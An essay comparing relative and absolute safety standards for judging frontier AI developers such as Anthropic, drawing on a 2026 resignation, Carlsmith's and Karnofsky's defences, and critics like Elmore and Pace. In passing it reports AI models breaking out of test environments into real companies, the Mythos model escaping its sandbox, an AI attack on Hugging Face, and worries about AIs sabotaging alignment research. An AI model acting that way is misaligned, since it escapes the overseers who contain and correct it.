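# Relative and Absolute Safety Standards in Judging Frontier AI Developers

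## What the two standards are and where they conflict

Relative and absolute safety standards are two ways of judging the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. A relative standard compares a company with its competitors, or with what would happen if the company did not exist. An absolute standard holds it to a fixed level of acceptable risk, whatever its competitors do. For people who think advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, the choice of standard affects whether they work for, pay or speak up for the company that seems least reckless, or refuse to support any of them. Most of the argument concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned with AI safety, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

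### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a thread on X. He had worked for three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press and admitted to more fear in private.

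Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. In his reply, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He continued to work at Anthropic after writing this.

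Alignment, Hubinger's field, means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Superintelligence, which no one has built, means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reported that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about a superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work.

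A post by Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, helps explain why that process frightens people who study alignment. He wrote that developers have methods that nudge models towards better behaviour, but none that robustly align them. Insofar as there is a plan, it is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment to align the next one better than people can align today's. If one generation goes subtly wrong, the error is in the system that is supposed to catch errors. Marks also pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, though no one had asked them to.

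Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate of something nobody knows how to measure, but it is similar to other researchers' estimates. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances lead to human extinction or something about as bad. When the question was specifically about such an outcome caused by people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. The second number should be smaller, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction. The answers depend a good deal on the wording, so the difference between 5% and 10% is unreliable.

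### What they agreed on

The three men's posts differ little on the facts. All three think extinction is a real possibility and could come soon. They also explain the companies' behaviour in much the same way. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but trust nobody else to behave responsibly, so they feel bound to build the technology themselves despite the danger. Marks wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He had also signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it.

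Coxon considered Anthropic somewhat better than its competitors, since many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would sooner or later have to cut corners. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, which is a relative standard. He left after concluding, some months in, that no company could currently be trusted to develop AI that does a broad range of tasks better than people, which is much closer to an absolute standard.

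He told Axios he spent four months at Anthropic, though it was only about two if TechSpot is right that he arrived in July. The case mostly doesn't rest on his word about what goes on inside the company, because colleagues who had strong reasons to contradict him confirmed his description. If it did, his short time there would be a serious weakness.

The disagreement is about what to do. Coxon argues that trying to solve alignment at racing speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he does not think anyone has earned that confidence. Marks wrote that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make the extinction-level outcomes less likely. Hubinger's reply contains no full argument for staying. Stanciuc took it to mean that Hubinger had decided the reasoning behind the race was good enough to keep working under,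 which is a fair guess.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon took a similar line, telling CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) objected that Amodei agreed about the problem but not the remedy. Coxon had said that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do, while Amodei, in an essay published the day before the interview, had ruled out including any halt to training in his plan for slowing down. Paddo saw "I agree with Jacob" as a way of staying in control. That may be right, but an executive who sincerely believed that a rival would use that control worse would have used the same words.

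### Ranking developers and permitting them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

A relative standard ranks frontier AI developers against each other, while an absolute standard determines whether any of them should be permitted to do this work at all. People often argue as if the ranking also settled whether the work should be permitted.

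A family that compares crash-test results before buying a car ranks the models and picks the safest one it can afford, even if they all score poorly. An aviation authority examining a new airliner checks it against a fixed requirement. If the wing breaks under a load it is supposed to bear, the authority withholds the certificate, even if a competitor's wing is weaker and even if that leaves no aircraft approved to fly. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, also compared AI with aviation in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), saying that the public does not tolerate airline crashes but does tolerate significant AI failures.

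The car buyer can consider only rankings because every new car must meet legal minimum standards, so even the worst one is tolerable. Without those rules, the safest car on sale might still be deadly. Frontier AI is closer to a car market without those rules. As paddo noted in September, the US federal review framework announced in August was still voluntary and unpublished.

The two standards conflict when even the safest developer poses an unacceptable risk. Let *r* be the chance that a given developer's work ends in catastrophe, and let *T* be the highest chance anyone ought to accept. The relative standard favors the developer with the lowest *r*, while the absolute standard permits only developers whose *r* is no greater than *T*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* is 1% and three developers have risks of 0.5%, 3% and 8%. Someone applying either standard would support the first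 developer. If all three risks were ten times higher, at 5%, 30% and 80%, the first developer would still be the safest, so the relative standard would still favor it, but the absolute standard would rule out all three because even the lowest risk would be five times the limit.

The two standards lead to the same choice of developer whenever at least one developer clears the bar, and they conflict when none does. The September exchange concerns a case where none does, and the people who stayed at Anthropic hardly dispute this. Hubinger's 10% is an estimate for AI as a whole, so it can't be used directly as Anthropic's *r*. But he gives that number and also says that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, so he is not claiming that the company would pass anything like aircraft certification.

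### Total risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A relative standard can require a developer to be safer than other developers, or to make the world safer than it would be if the developer did not exist. A developer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It helps to distinguish total risk, which is the whole chance of catastrophe, from marginal risk, which is what a particular action adds to a stated baseline. Marginal risk is negative if the action makes catastrophe less likely.

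In another example with invented numbers, a single developer, B, works without hurry and has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe. Then a more careful company, A, enters the field, and the two race. Each is equally likely to reach superintelligence first. The chance of catastrophe is 16% if A gets there first and 24% if B does, up from 18% because B is now rushing. The overall chance is the average of the two, 20%. A's entry has raised the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, even though A is much safer than B.

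Suppose instead that B would have rushed even without A, because of another competitor or its own ambition. The risk without A is then 24%, and A's arrival lowers the total by four points. A's conduct and its place in the ranking are the same in both cases. Whether A raises or lowers the total risk depends entirely on what the other developers would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Applying an absolute standard doesn't require answering that question, because a total risk of 20% is far above what any aviation authority would accept.

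For the same reason, it is a bit too simple to cast Coxon as the absolutist and his former colleagues as the relativists. Part of his complaint is about the baseline, that is, how bad the alternatives really are. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, and that this paranoia can help justify pushing ahead. His remark about "better trajectories" is also a comparison, but he compares racing with coordination, while the people who stayed compare Anthropic with whoever would lead in its absence. He called himself optimistic about coordination and thought that a recent attack by AI models on the AI company Hugging Face had made agreements between American developers more viable. Someone who shared his standards but expected such agreements to be out of reach could still stay.

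### What counts as support

Support can mean working for a developer, funding it, buying from it, praising it or backing it politically, and one of these may be justified when another is not. A customer who will use some chatbot in any case is in a similar position to the car buyer. A legislator deciding whether companies may train a self-improving system at all is in a similar position to the aviation authority, and would be confusing the two roles by allowing it because one company is the most careful.

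Work should be divided further, into capabilities and safety. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks study how to make them safe. Someone who thought that no company should be advancing the frontier, and that as many people as possible should be studying alignment, could have advised Coxon to leave and the other two to stay. (Coxon went further and, as Stanciuc reported, said he was leaving the industry altogether.) The division is imperfect, because a respected safety researcher also supports the employer by improving its reputation.

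### The questions in dispute

How a developer should be judged depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that if they are much harder than that, things look grim for everyone. This leaves open how likely alignment is to succeed and how much a developer's care changes the odds.

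Even if care matters a great deal, it is unclear how much more of it the best developer takes than the rest, and whether anyone outside the companies can tell. Amodei argues for staying at the frontier because a responsible company there raises standards across the industry, but its presence may instead mainly make the others hurry.

Setting the bar also requires deciding how large a chance of catastrophe a society may accept in return for what AI offers, and who is entitled to accept it. Coxon objected partly to the venue, writing that a gamble like this should not be launched from "a private company's Slack". Another question is whether any of the risk estimates that several company leaders have published are compatible with the limits that governments set for other dangerous technologies.

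People who judge developers only against one another may also forget, over the years, what they would once have found unacceptable. Does this happen in general, and has it happened among people judging frontier AI developers?

Could a developer that fails the absolute standard today meet it by promising to stop when stated safety conditions are not met? Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all said in the week after the resignation that AI development needs to slow down. Would a promise from one of them be enough, or would it take an agreement that binds them all?

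## The case for supporting the most cautious developer

The case for supporting the most cautious developer is counterfactual, because it depends on a comparison with what would happen without that developer. If other companies will build superintelligence anyway, it matters who gets there first and how they work, and a developer that takes more care than its rivals deserves help even though its work is dangerous.

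Joe Carlsmith makes this case most fully in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from November 2025. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he came to lead a team studying the risks of advanced AI. He was leaving to help write Claude's model spec, which describes how the model ought to behave. He showed the post to both employers before publishing it, but spoke only for himself.

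### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He sees a serious chance that Anthropic will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it, and he thinks everyone who works there should face that directly. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

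He also does not think that anyone has an adequate plan. An adequate plan would reduce the risk to a level that "a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept", which is an absolute standard, and he says that Anthropic fails it along with everybody else. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and doing so made him more pessimistic. The plan is either to get lucky or to have AIs solve the problem. People would be lucky if controlling superintelligent systems did not require rapid advances in scientific understanding. Otherwise, they would depend on the approach Marks described, in which AIs somewhat short of superintelligence do the research. They would have little experience of these AIs, would struggle to check their work and could not rule out sabotage. They would also have to get the critical steps right the first time, because a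 failure that ended civilisation would leave no chance to try again.

Carlsmith accepts that advanced AI could bring serious medical and economic benefits, but he denies that they justify building superintelligence with today's understanding. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years for a safer version.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay he wrote after joining Anthropic, Carlsmith calculates how much safety research must reduce risk to justify delaying superintelligence. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay gives the average person an extra 0.75% chance of dying before it arrives. For that person, the delay is worth it if a year of research cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage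 points. The threshold is lower for humanity as a whole. He puts the yearly chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, ends civilisation at 0.1%, so a cut of more than 0.1 points a year would be enough. He thinks that if the risk starts moderately high, researchers could quite easily achieve cuts of that size for several years, though maybe not for decades.

All of this assumes that everyone waits, and the calculation changes if others will not. Carlsmith writes that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead. He adds that people can abuse this reasoning, for example when they mostly want to be part of the action. The defence of Anthropic therefore needs two premises: that others will build superintelligence if Anthropic does not, and that Anthropic's presence in the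 race makes the outcome better. He argues for his concessions at length, but much of his support for these two premises is personal judgement.

### Would someone else build it?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, has made the fuller argument for the first premise. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he rejected the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. On the common view, a company that races is part of the problem, like a person who drops litter.

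Karnofsky thinks that too many people in AI do not want to slow down at all, because they doubt the risks or are willing to run them. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, since they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring. Even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly. He would like it to slow, other things being equal, but he thinks that slowing it this way would do more harm than good.

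Carlsmith makes a similar point when he argues that Anthropic need not shut down alone. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should follow the policy it would want everyone who reasons the same way to follow. Anthropic would presumably want everyone to stop, so perhaps it should stop. Carlsmith replies that the argument holds only if other developers' choices correlate with Anthropic's, and some competitors say they will continue regardless.

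These are claims about what other people want, and Karnofsky's main evidence was his sense of what the big players say in different settings. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China secretly wished they could slow down. He also thought that almost nothing would change if everyone suddenly said what they really believed. Events in September 2026 partly tested this view. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation thread had more than 115 million views by the following day, and within a week Musk and Altman had both said that AI development needs to slow down. Such statements are easy to make, and Karnofsky had warned that people who say they want to slow down may not mean it, but the premise still looks weaker than it did when he defended it.

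Coxon asked his fellow researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The counterfactual argument works well against the claim that a single resignation, or a single company's closure, would stop the race, but much less well against Coxon's suggestion, because hundreds of insiders can demand new rules together without any of them resigning.

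In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, Samin flatly denies that the technology is coming whether people like it or not. He thinks the companies could not carry on if 8 billion people knew what many of the forum's readers know. He also asks what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly earlier than OpenAI would have. If both systems are certain to kill everyone, it does no good. The case for supporting the more careful company depends on that company having a materially better chance of success, and how much better depends on how hard alignment is.

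Carlsmith's later essay makes the dependence on rivals more exact. He imagines two countries, of which yours has a 50% chance of causing extinction if it builds superintelligence first, while the other has a 60% chance. If the other country is certain to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, because getting there first lowers the risk by ten percentage points and puts you in charge if things go well. But suppose the risk falls to 10% if neither country rushes. Rushing against a patient rival then adds 40 points. So your country should probably rush in the first case and wait in the second, even though its opinion of its own safety is the same in both. A country that assumes its rival will rush can cause both to rush. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave.

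He also mentions a possibility that weakens the defence more. His numbers so far apply only if one superintelligence replaces the other. If both countries build one, and either system can go wrong independently, humanity survives only if both go right. On his numbers, the chance of that is 50% of 40%, or 20%. The risk is then 80%, compared with 60% if the rival builds alone, so staying out is safer even against a rival that rushes. The defence therefore needs more than the claim that somebody else will build superintelligence. Anthropic's systems must also displace more dangerous ones or help make them safer, because otherwise they add to the danger.

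### What a careful developer can do

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation, meaning that its likely benefits, weighted by their probability, exceed its likely harms. His main reason is that frontier developers are unusually well placed to take certain useful actions, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to take them. In a footnote he gives examples:

- setting good industry norms and practices, and pushing others to adopt them
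- doing alignment research on frontier models and sharing the results
- studying and publicising demonstrations of frightening model behaviour
- switching, at the right time, to large amounts of alignment research done by AIs
- arguing for the right regulations and pauses
- understanding the technical situation in detail and informing the public and decision-makers
- "freaking out at the right time and in the right way", if that becomes appropriate
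- steering AI development in wiser directions generally

Some of these actions cost a company little. Publishing alignment research, for example, may also help it hire. But a company that turned most of its computing power over to alignment research, or campaigned for a pause that would bind it too, could lose the race. He says he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does such things at a significant, and especially a crippling, cost to its business. This is a large qualification, because the expensive actions would matter most in an emergency. Although the list is good evidence that a careful company can do many useful things at modest cost, it is weak evidence that the company would take the expensive actions.

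Karnofsky's version of the case relies on safety measures that are easy to adopt. He told 80,000 Hours that a careful frontier company can make such measures practical enough for its rivals to copy. It can also attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pushes other companies to behave better, and it can tell the public how its models act. He drew on his experience of funding campaigns for farm animals. Activists who asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise cage-free eggs got much further than those who wanted everyone to give up meat, because the companies could afford to say yes. He acknowledged that this approach applies a relative standard, since it aims to make the situation better without making it good. He does not think it is enough, because as far as he can tell, nobody can get the risk down to a low level without government rules that bind every company.

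There is some evidence that safety measures spread through the industry. Karnofsky's examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and constitutional AI, which trains them to follow written principles. He acknowledged, though, that some people think these methods spread because they make AI more useful, and doubt that they reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

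Anthropic made a more expensive choice in April 2026, when it held back Mythos, its most powerful model, after finding that the model was so good at hacking that it had broken out of its test environment. In *Dario's weird race to the top*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) took this as a sign that Amodei's strategy was working, at least so far. Bau had long admired Anthropic, but the idea that it should build dangerous systems before someone less careful did had always seemed to him a little odd, "convenient, even". The decision impressed him because Anthropic was giving up revenue while competing with OpenAI for customers, whereas he thought OpenAI had nothing to lose when it held back a much weaker model, GPT-2, in 2019.

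This is decent evidence that the company will sacrifice something for safety. But it paused the release after training the model, so it had already created a dangerous system. Bau himself also expected investors and the national security establishment to want the pause to end quickly.

Anthropic also does harm by competing, because it speeds up its rivals, brings dangerous AI closer and takes part in risky development itself. Carlsmith accepts all of this but judges that the good outweighs the harm. He doesn't put a number on either, so this judgement, which is central to the defence, is an impression, though a well-informed one. One of his tests is to picture the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the version without it. He warns that anyone trying this should also picture what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since some of them might be more useful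 in governments, non-profits or other companies. He also says he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good for the world.

A bleaker defence holds that building a superhuman intelligence that nobody understands may be the worst idea in history, but that people will try it regardless, and Anthropic is "above replacement level" among those trying. The phrase comes from baseball, where statisticians compare a player with the substitute a team could easily hire. Because a player can be above replacement level on a terrible team, the phrase has the merit of ranking Anthropic above other developers without implying that Anthropic or the overall effort is good.

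The comparison also favors Anthropic a little too much. A baseball team must field nine players, so a missing player is always replaced, but the number of frontier developers isn't fixed. If Anthropic closed, its rivals would gain investment and some of its staff. Yet even Karnofsky expects that some people would stop working on capabilities and that progress would slow a little. Anthropic should be judged against that smaller, slower race, which is a harder test than comparing it with an imaginary company of the same size and worse practices.

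### The company and the job

Carlsmith does not think his own decision depends on whether Anthropic is good for the world. To a first approximation, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so working for a harmful institution does harm. But a particular job can counteract that harm. An engineer who repairs the safety valves at a chemical plant may do a lot of good even if the plant should never have opened. Carlsmith thinks the people he knows who are concerned with AI safety and work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful are right to be there. He also thinks Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic, are right to work at Anthropic.

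Good consequences may not settle the matter, because some moral rules forbid taking part in a wrong even when taking part would help. Here he relies on what he calls a reasonably strong intuition that these jobs are permissible, and he says he will not try to resolve the whole question. Many people share that intuition, but it covers only those whose own work makes AI safer. A researcher who makes the models more capable, or an investor who pays for them, needs the stronger claim that Anthropic as a whole does good.

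Carlsmith acknowledges that his own work on a model spec may do little to prevent loss of control, because most of that danger may come from AIs that disobey their spec. He still thinks the work is worth trying, since an AI that obeys its spec may do something terrible that the spec allows, and the line between obeying and disobeying is often blurred. The content of a spec also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

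Another objection is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI risk. Concentrating them in one company may encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company, and everyone suffers if it goes wrong. Carlsmith calls this a real concern and accepts that he is making it worse.

Karnofsky makes a better argument, which is that if careful people prefer careful companies, being careful helps a company hire. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be extremely bad if most of the best safety people went to the worst companies, because that would reverse the incentive. He suggested that perhaps eight or nine in ten should go to the most responsible company they can find, and the rest elsewhere. He also observed that companies that lose their safety staff tend to move capabilities researchers into the empty jobs. He meant this as a caution about joining a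 reckless company, since a newcomer may only displace someone who would have done the work anyway. The same caution applies to joining Anthropic, because it has plenty of safety-minded people to choose from.

People who want to slow AI down might also do better outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist a slowdown. Carlsmith replies that a slowdown would give people time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that work. He adds that a company can help bring about a slowdown, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger.

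This did not satisfy Greg Colbourn, who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. He thought Carlsmith could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat working towards an international treaty. The philosopher Richard Chappell answered that the two disagreed about how strong the objections and responses were, and that he was inclined to side with Carlsmith. Colbourn overstated his case when he said that the post completely ignored the option of opposing the company. But he had noticed a real gap, because much of Carlsmith's uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and Carlsmith chose not to explain his thinking on that, so nobody else can check it.

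### Pay, equity and endorsement

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so they stand to lose money if the company slows down. On LessWrong, a reader asked Carlsmith why someone whose work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe would accept shares. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, and that a decision such as leaving the race could cost shareholders a lot of money. He planned to take the shares for now and keep thinking about it. He wanted to be able to donate some of the money, and said he also cared about security, freedom and his family.

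An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought that owning shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and had pledged half the shares to charity. Another reader pointed out that people can be influenced without noticing. As the employee acknowledged, giving the money away does not remove the bias, because a donor also wants the company to succeed. The company adds to this incentive by matching donations, at three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity. The employee's main argument was that colleagues and surroundings distort people's judgement far more than shares do. That is plausible, but it hardly helps the defence, because employees can refuse shares but cannot avoid working with colleagues.

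Karnofsky's stake is much larger, because his wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, put the family's stake in the tens and conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry totally legitimate and said that people should consider whether his arguments made sense rather than trust him. Outsiders can do that for some arguments, such as the reasoning about stag hunts, but they lack the information to judge his claims about what rivals want or any insider's sense of how Anthropic would behave under pressure. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, or become his to keep. That makes it harder to accuse him of talking up the company's value, but it does not make him better informed about its rivals.

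Joining a company also lends it credibility. Carlsmith worries that his choice will make people trust Anthropic more than they should, and he wrote the post partly to show how limited his endorsement is. He feels more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors. He is also substantially more worried about misalignment than he thinks Anthropic's typical employee is, suspects he would push harder for regulation, and criticises the company for once using secret agreements that stopped departing staff from disparaging it. Under the terms he negotiated, Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects in his own name. This is a serious attempt to deal with the problem, but many more people will hear that a well-known researcher of AI risk joined Anthropic than will read his reservations, and he admits some misplaced trust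 may be inevitable.

### When Anthropic should leave the race

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or public alignment research. Until then, he wants it to be ready to join the right kind of effort to ensure that no one builds superintelligence, and to be extremely vigilant about the marginal risk of its work.

In the later essay, Carlsmith lists several reasons why a developer might drop out on its own. It may find the risks of continuing too high, hope to reduce the pressure on others, or want to follow the policy it would like everyone in its position to follow. It may also decide that it would be unacceptable for it to destroy humanity, even if someone else will do so anyway. A developer that accepted this last reason would have to give up the counterfactual defence, because it would no longer matter what its rivals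 were about to do. Carlsmith does not say how much weight this reason deserves. He points out that dropping out alone may achieve little, since the remaining companies will still pose the danger, although research the departing company gives away could help somewhat.

In a reply to Carlsmith's post, Michael Dickens asked under what conditions it would be a good idea for Anthropic to drop out. Carlsmith names none in the post. Karnofsky has described his own conditions, which depend partly on what a pause would accomplish. Another reader, Michaël Trazzi, asked whether investors would simply replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. As he understood it, they could not do so directly, because as of November 2024 the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the company's five board seats. But he thought a large enough majority of voting shareholders could perhaps change the trust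 first.

Carlsmith, a careful defender of Anthropic, wishes he were more confident that the company would leave if leaving were the right choice, given the commercial and institutional momentum against it. Supporting the company now adds to that momentum, because every new customer, investor and talented employee makes it more valuable and gives it more to lose by leaving. Someone who supports Anthropic on the understanding that it will stop in time needs a reason to expect that it will accept that loss.

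## The case that the most cautious developer is still unacceptable

Some critics would refuse to support Anthropic even if they were sure it would stop in time. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, takes this position in *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed"). When people ask why she attacks Anthropic even though there are worse companies, she answers that it does the same harm as the rest by trying to build superintelligence, and adds a harm of its own by persuading people that someone can build it safely.

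Elmore's short, angry essay mixes three objections that need separate answers. The first is that nobody may expose everyone else to a serious risk of death without their consent. The second is political, that a developer with a good reputation makes the whole industry look respectable and so makes a halt harder to get. Elmore also objects to the reasoning, because any developer can say that someone worse would take its place. A person can accept one of these objections and reject the others. If Anthropic's lobbying turned out to have made a halt more likely, the political objection would fail, but the company would still not have asked anyone's permission.

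### Consent

In the LessWrong thread under Samin's post, one participant saw "no principle" for letting Anthropic build a technology that could end humanity while forbidding everyone else to. On this view, no company should build it. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, defended the position at length against the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda.

Pace thinks that building a machine that may kill everyone is forbidden in the way that murder is. If several people are planning to murder Bob, he wrote, you may not murder Bob yourself by a method that is slightly less likely to work. He allows that breaking the rule might sometimes seem to have better consequences, but he would keep it anyway because people are bad at foreseeing the knock-on effects. His example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 after spending its customers' deposits. Pace imagines Bankman-Fried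 regretting particular deals and political manoeuvres, when he should obviously have drawn the line at using customers' money. If AI ends in disaster, Pace expects people to debate how Amodei should have handled Washington, but he will say that the developers should not have raced.

Nanda replied that ordinary morality makes exceptions to its prohibitions. He held that Allied soldiers were right to kill in the Second World War and that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He thinks nuclear weapons are terrible but does not want a country to give them up while its rivals keep theirs. He also thought murder was a poor comparison, because the victim lives if nobody attacks him, whereas another company may kill everyone even if Anthropic holds back. If only one developer could cause extinction, Nanda would call it highly reckless to push ahead, since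 stopping would remove the risk. He and Pace agree on that case but disagree about whether the presence of other developers changes what a developer may do.

Pace reasonably answered that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying stranger without permission has done wrong, and that the family can sue if the stranger dies. He was less sure about nuclear weapons. If he believed that nuclear winter seriously threatened humanity's existence, he would find it plausible that a country ought to disarm alone, and he would think it should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm. Few people would agree that a country should disarm alone, but many more could accept that it should campaign.

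A limit like Pace's may give little guidance once others have broken it. It requires Anthropic to stop, but it is much less help to a government that has to buy AI from somebody, or to a safety researcher choosing between employers that have all broken it. A limit on imposing risk, unlike one on killing, also needs a threshold, since every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians without asking them. But insiders estimate the risk from AI at 10% or more, and I doubt that many people would need an exact threshold to judge that too high.

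Pace described two kinds of company that he might call morally murky rather than evil. One would announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, lobby hard for the government to shut down its industry, and carry on only if nobody acted. The other would promise never to develop or release frontier capabilities, hold its staff to the same promise even after they left, and use its position to teach the public about the danger. He thought no existing company resembled either.

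Nanda took this to mean that they disagreed only about which reasons were good enough. Another participant said that warning people and inviting them to stop you is more like asking for their consent than having a good reason. Nanda found that much more reasonable. He was happy to expect Anthropic to act in ways that would leave everyone better off if all developers did the same, but he doubted that a society's failure to stop a company amounts to consent, because governments often fail to do what informed citizens would want. His doubt seems fair, since people who have barely heard of a risk haven't agreed to it by doing nothing.

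Anthropic has moved some way towards the first of Pace's companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, and that his proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. But blocking particular releases is much less than closing an industry, and Amodei's plan for slowing down, published in September, excluded any halt to training.

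In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, asks for less than Pace does. He wants people who make decisions about dangerous technology to seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. He points out that the Manhattan Project was hidden from most of Congress. A company could follow this principle without closing, but it would have to tell legislators plainly what its staff believe about the risk.

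One participant in the LessWrong thread expected worldwide riots if people understood that companies were creating minds with a double-digit chance of killing them all. This writer doubted that many would calm down on hearing that other companies had already put their lives at risk, because the common intuition is that risking extinction is unacceptable. Someone replied that the people who built nuclear weapons also risked killing everyone, and no worldwide riots followed. Coxon's resignation has since put the estimates before a very large audience. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, held the company to a fixed limit, but the general reaction fell well short of riots, perhaps because most people did not believe the estimates.

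### Reputation and the chances of a halt

Elmore's political objection is that one company with a good reputation protects the others from regulation, because many people, she writes, feel unable to oppose the AI industry unless all of it is bad. She also blames Anthropic for spreading the idea that safety researchers have to build frontier AI to study it, which gave idealistic young people permission to work on capabilities.

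Elmore also makes a tactical argument. If campaigners targeted only xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and succeeded, they would leave Anthropic as the only one of the four still racing and help it win. This is a problem for anyone who wants a halt and plans to start with the worst offenders. Her solution is to oppose anyone building superintelligence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the danger for more than two decades, once accepted the argument for being the careful builder but has come round to a similar position. By Elmore's account, it once hoped to build superintelligence itself and use it to prevent anyone else from doing so, a plan known as a pivotal act. It now works towards a global treaty.

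Elmore suspects that Anthropic's leaders still have a pivotal act in mind. She thinks they want to become the favoured developer of the US national security establishment and then dominate the world once Claude is superintelligent. She offers little evidence, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude fits poorly with a plan to win its favour. Elmore instead sees the dispute as an early sign of a company powerful enough to refuse an elected government. If both cooperation and conflict with the government count as evidence of the plan, it is hard to know what would count against it.

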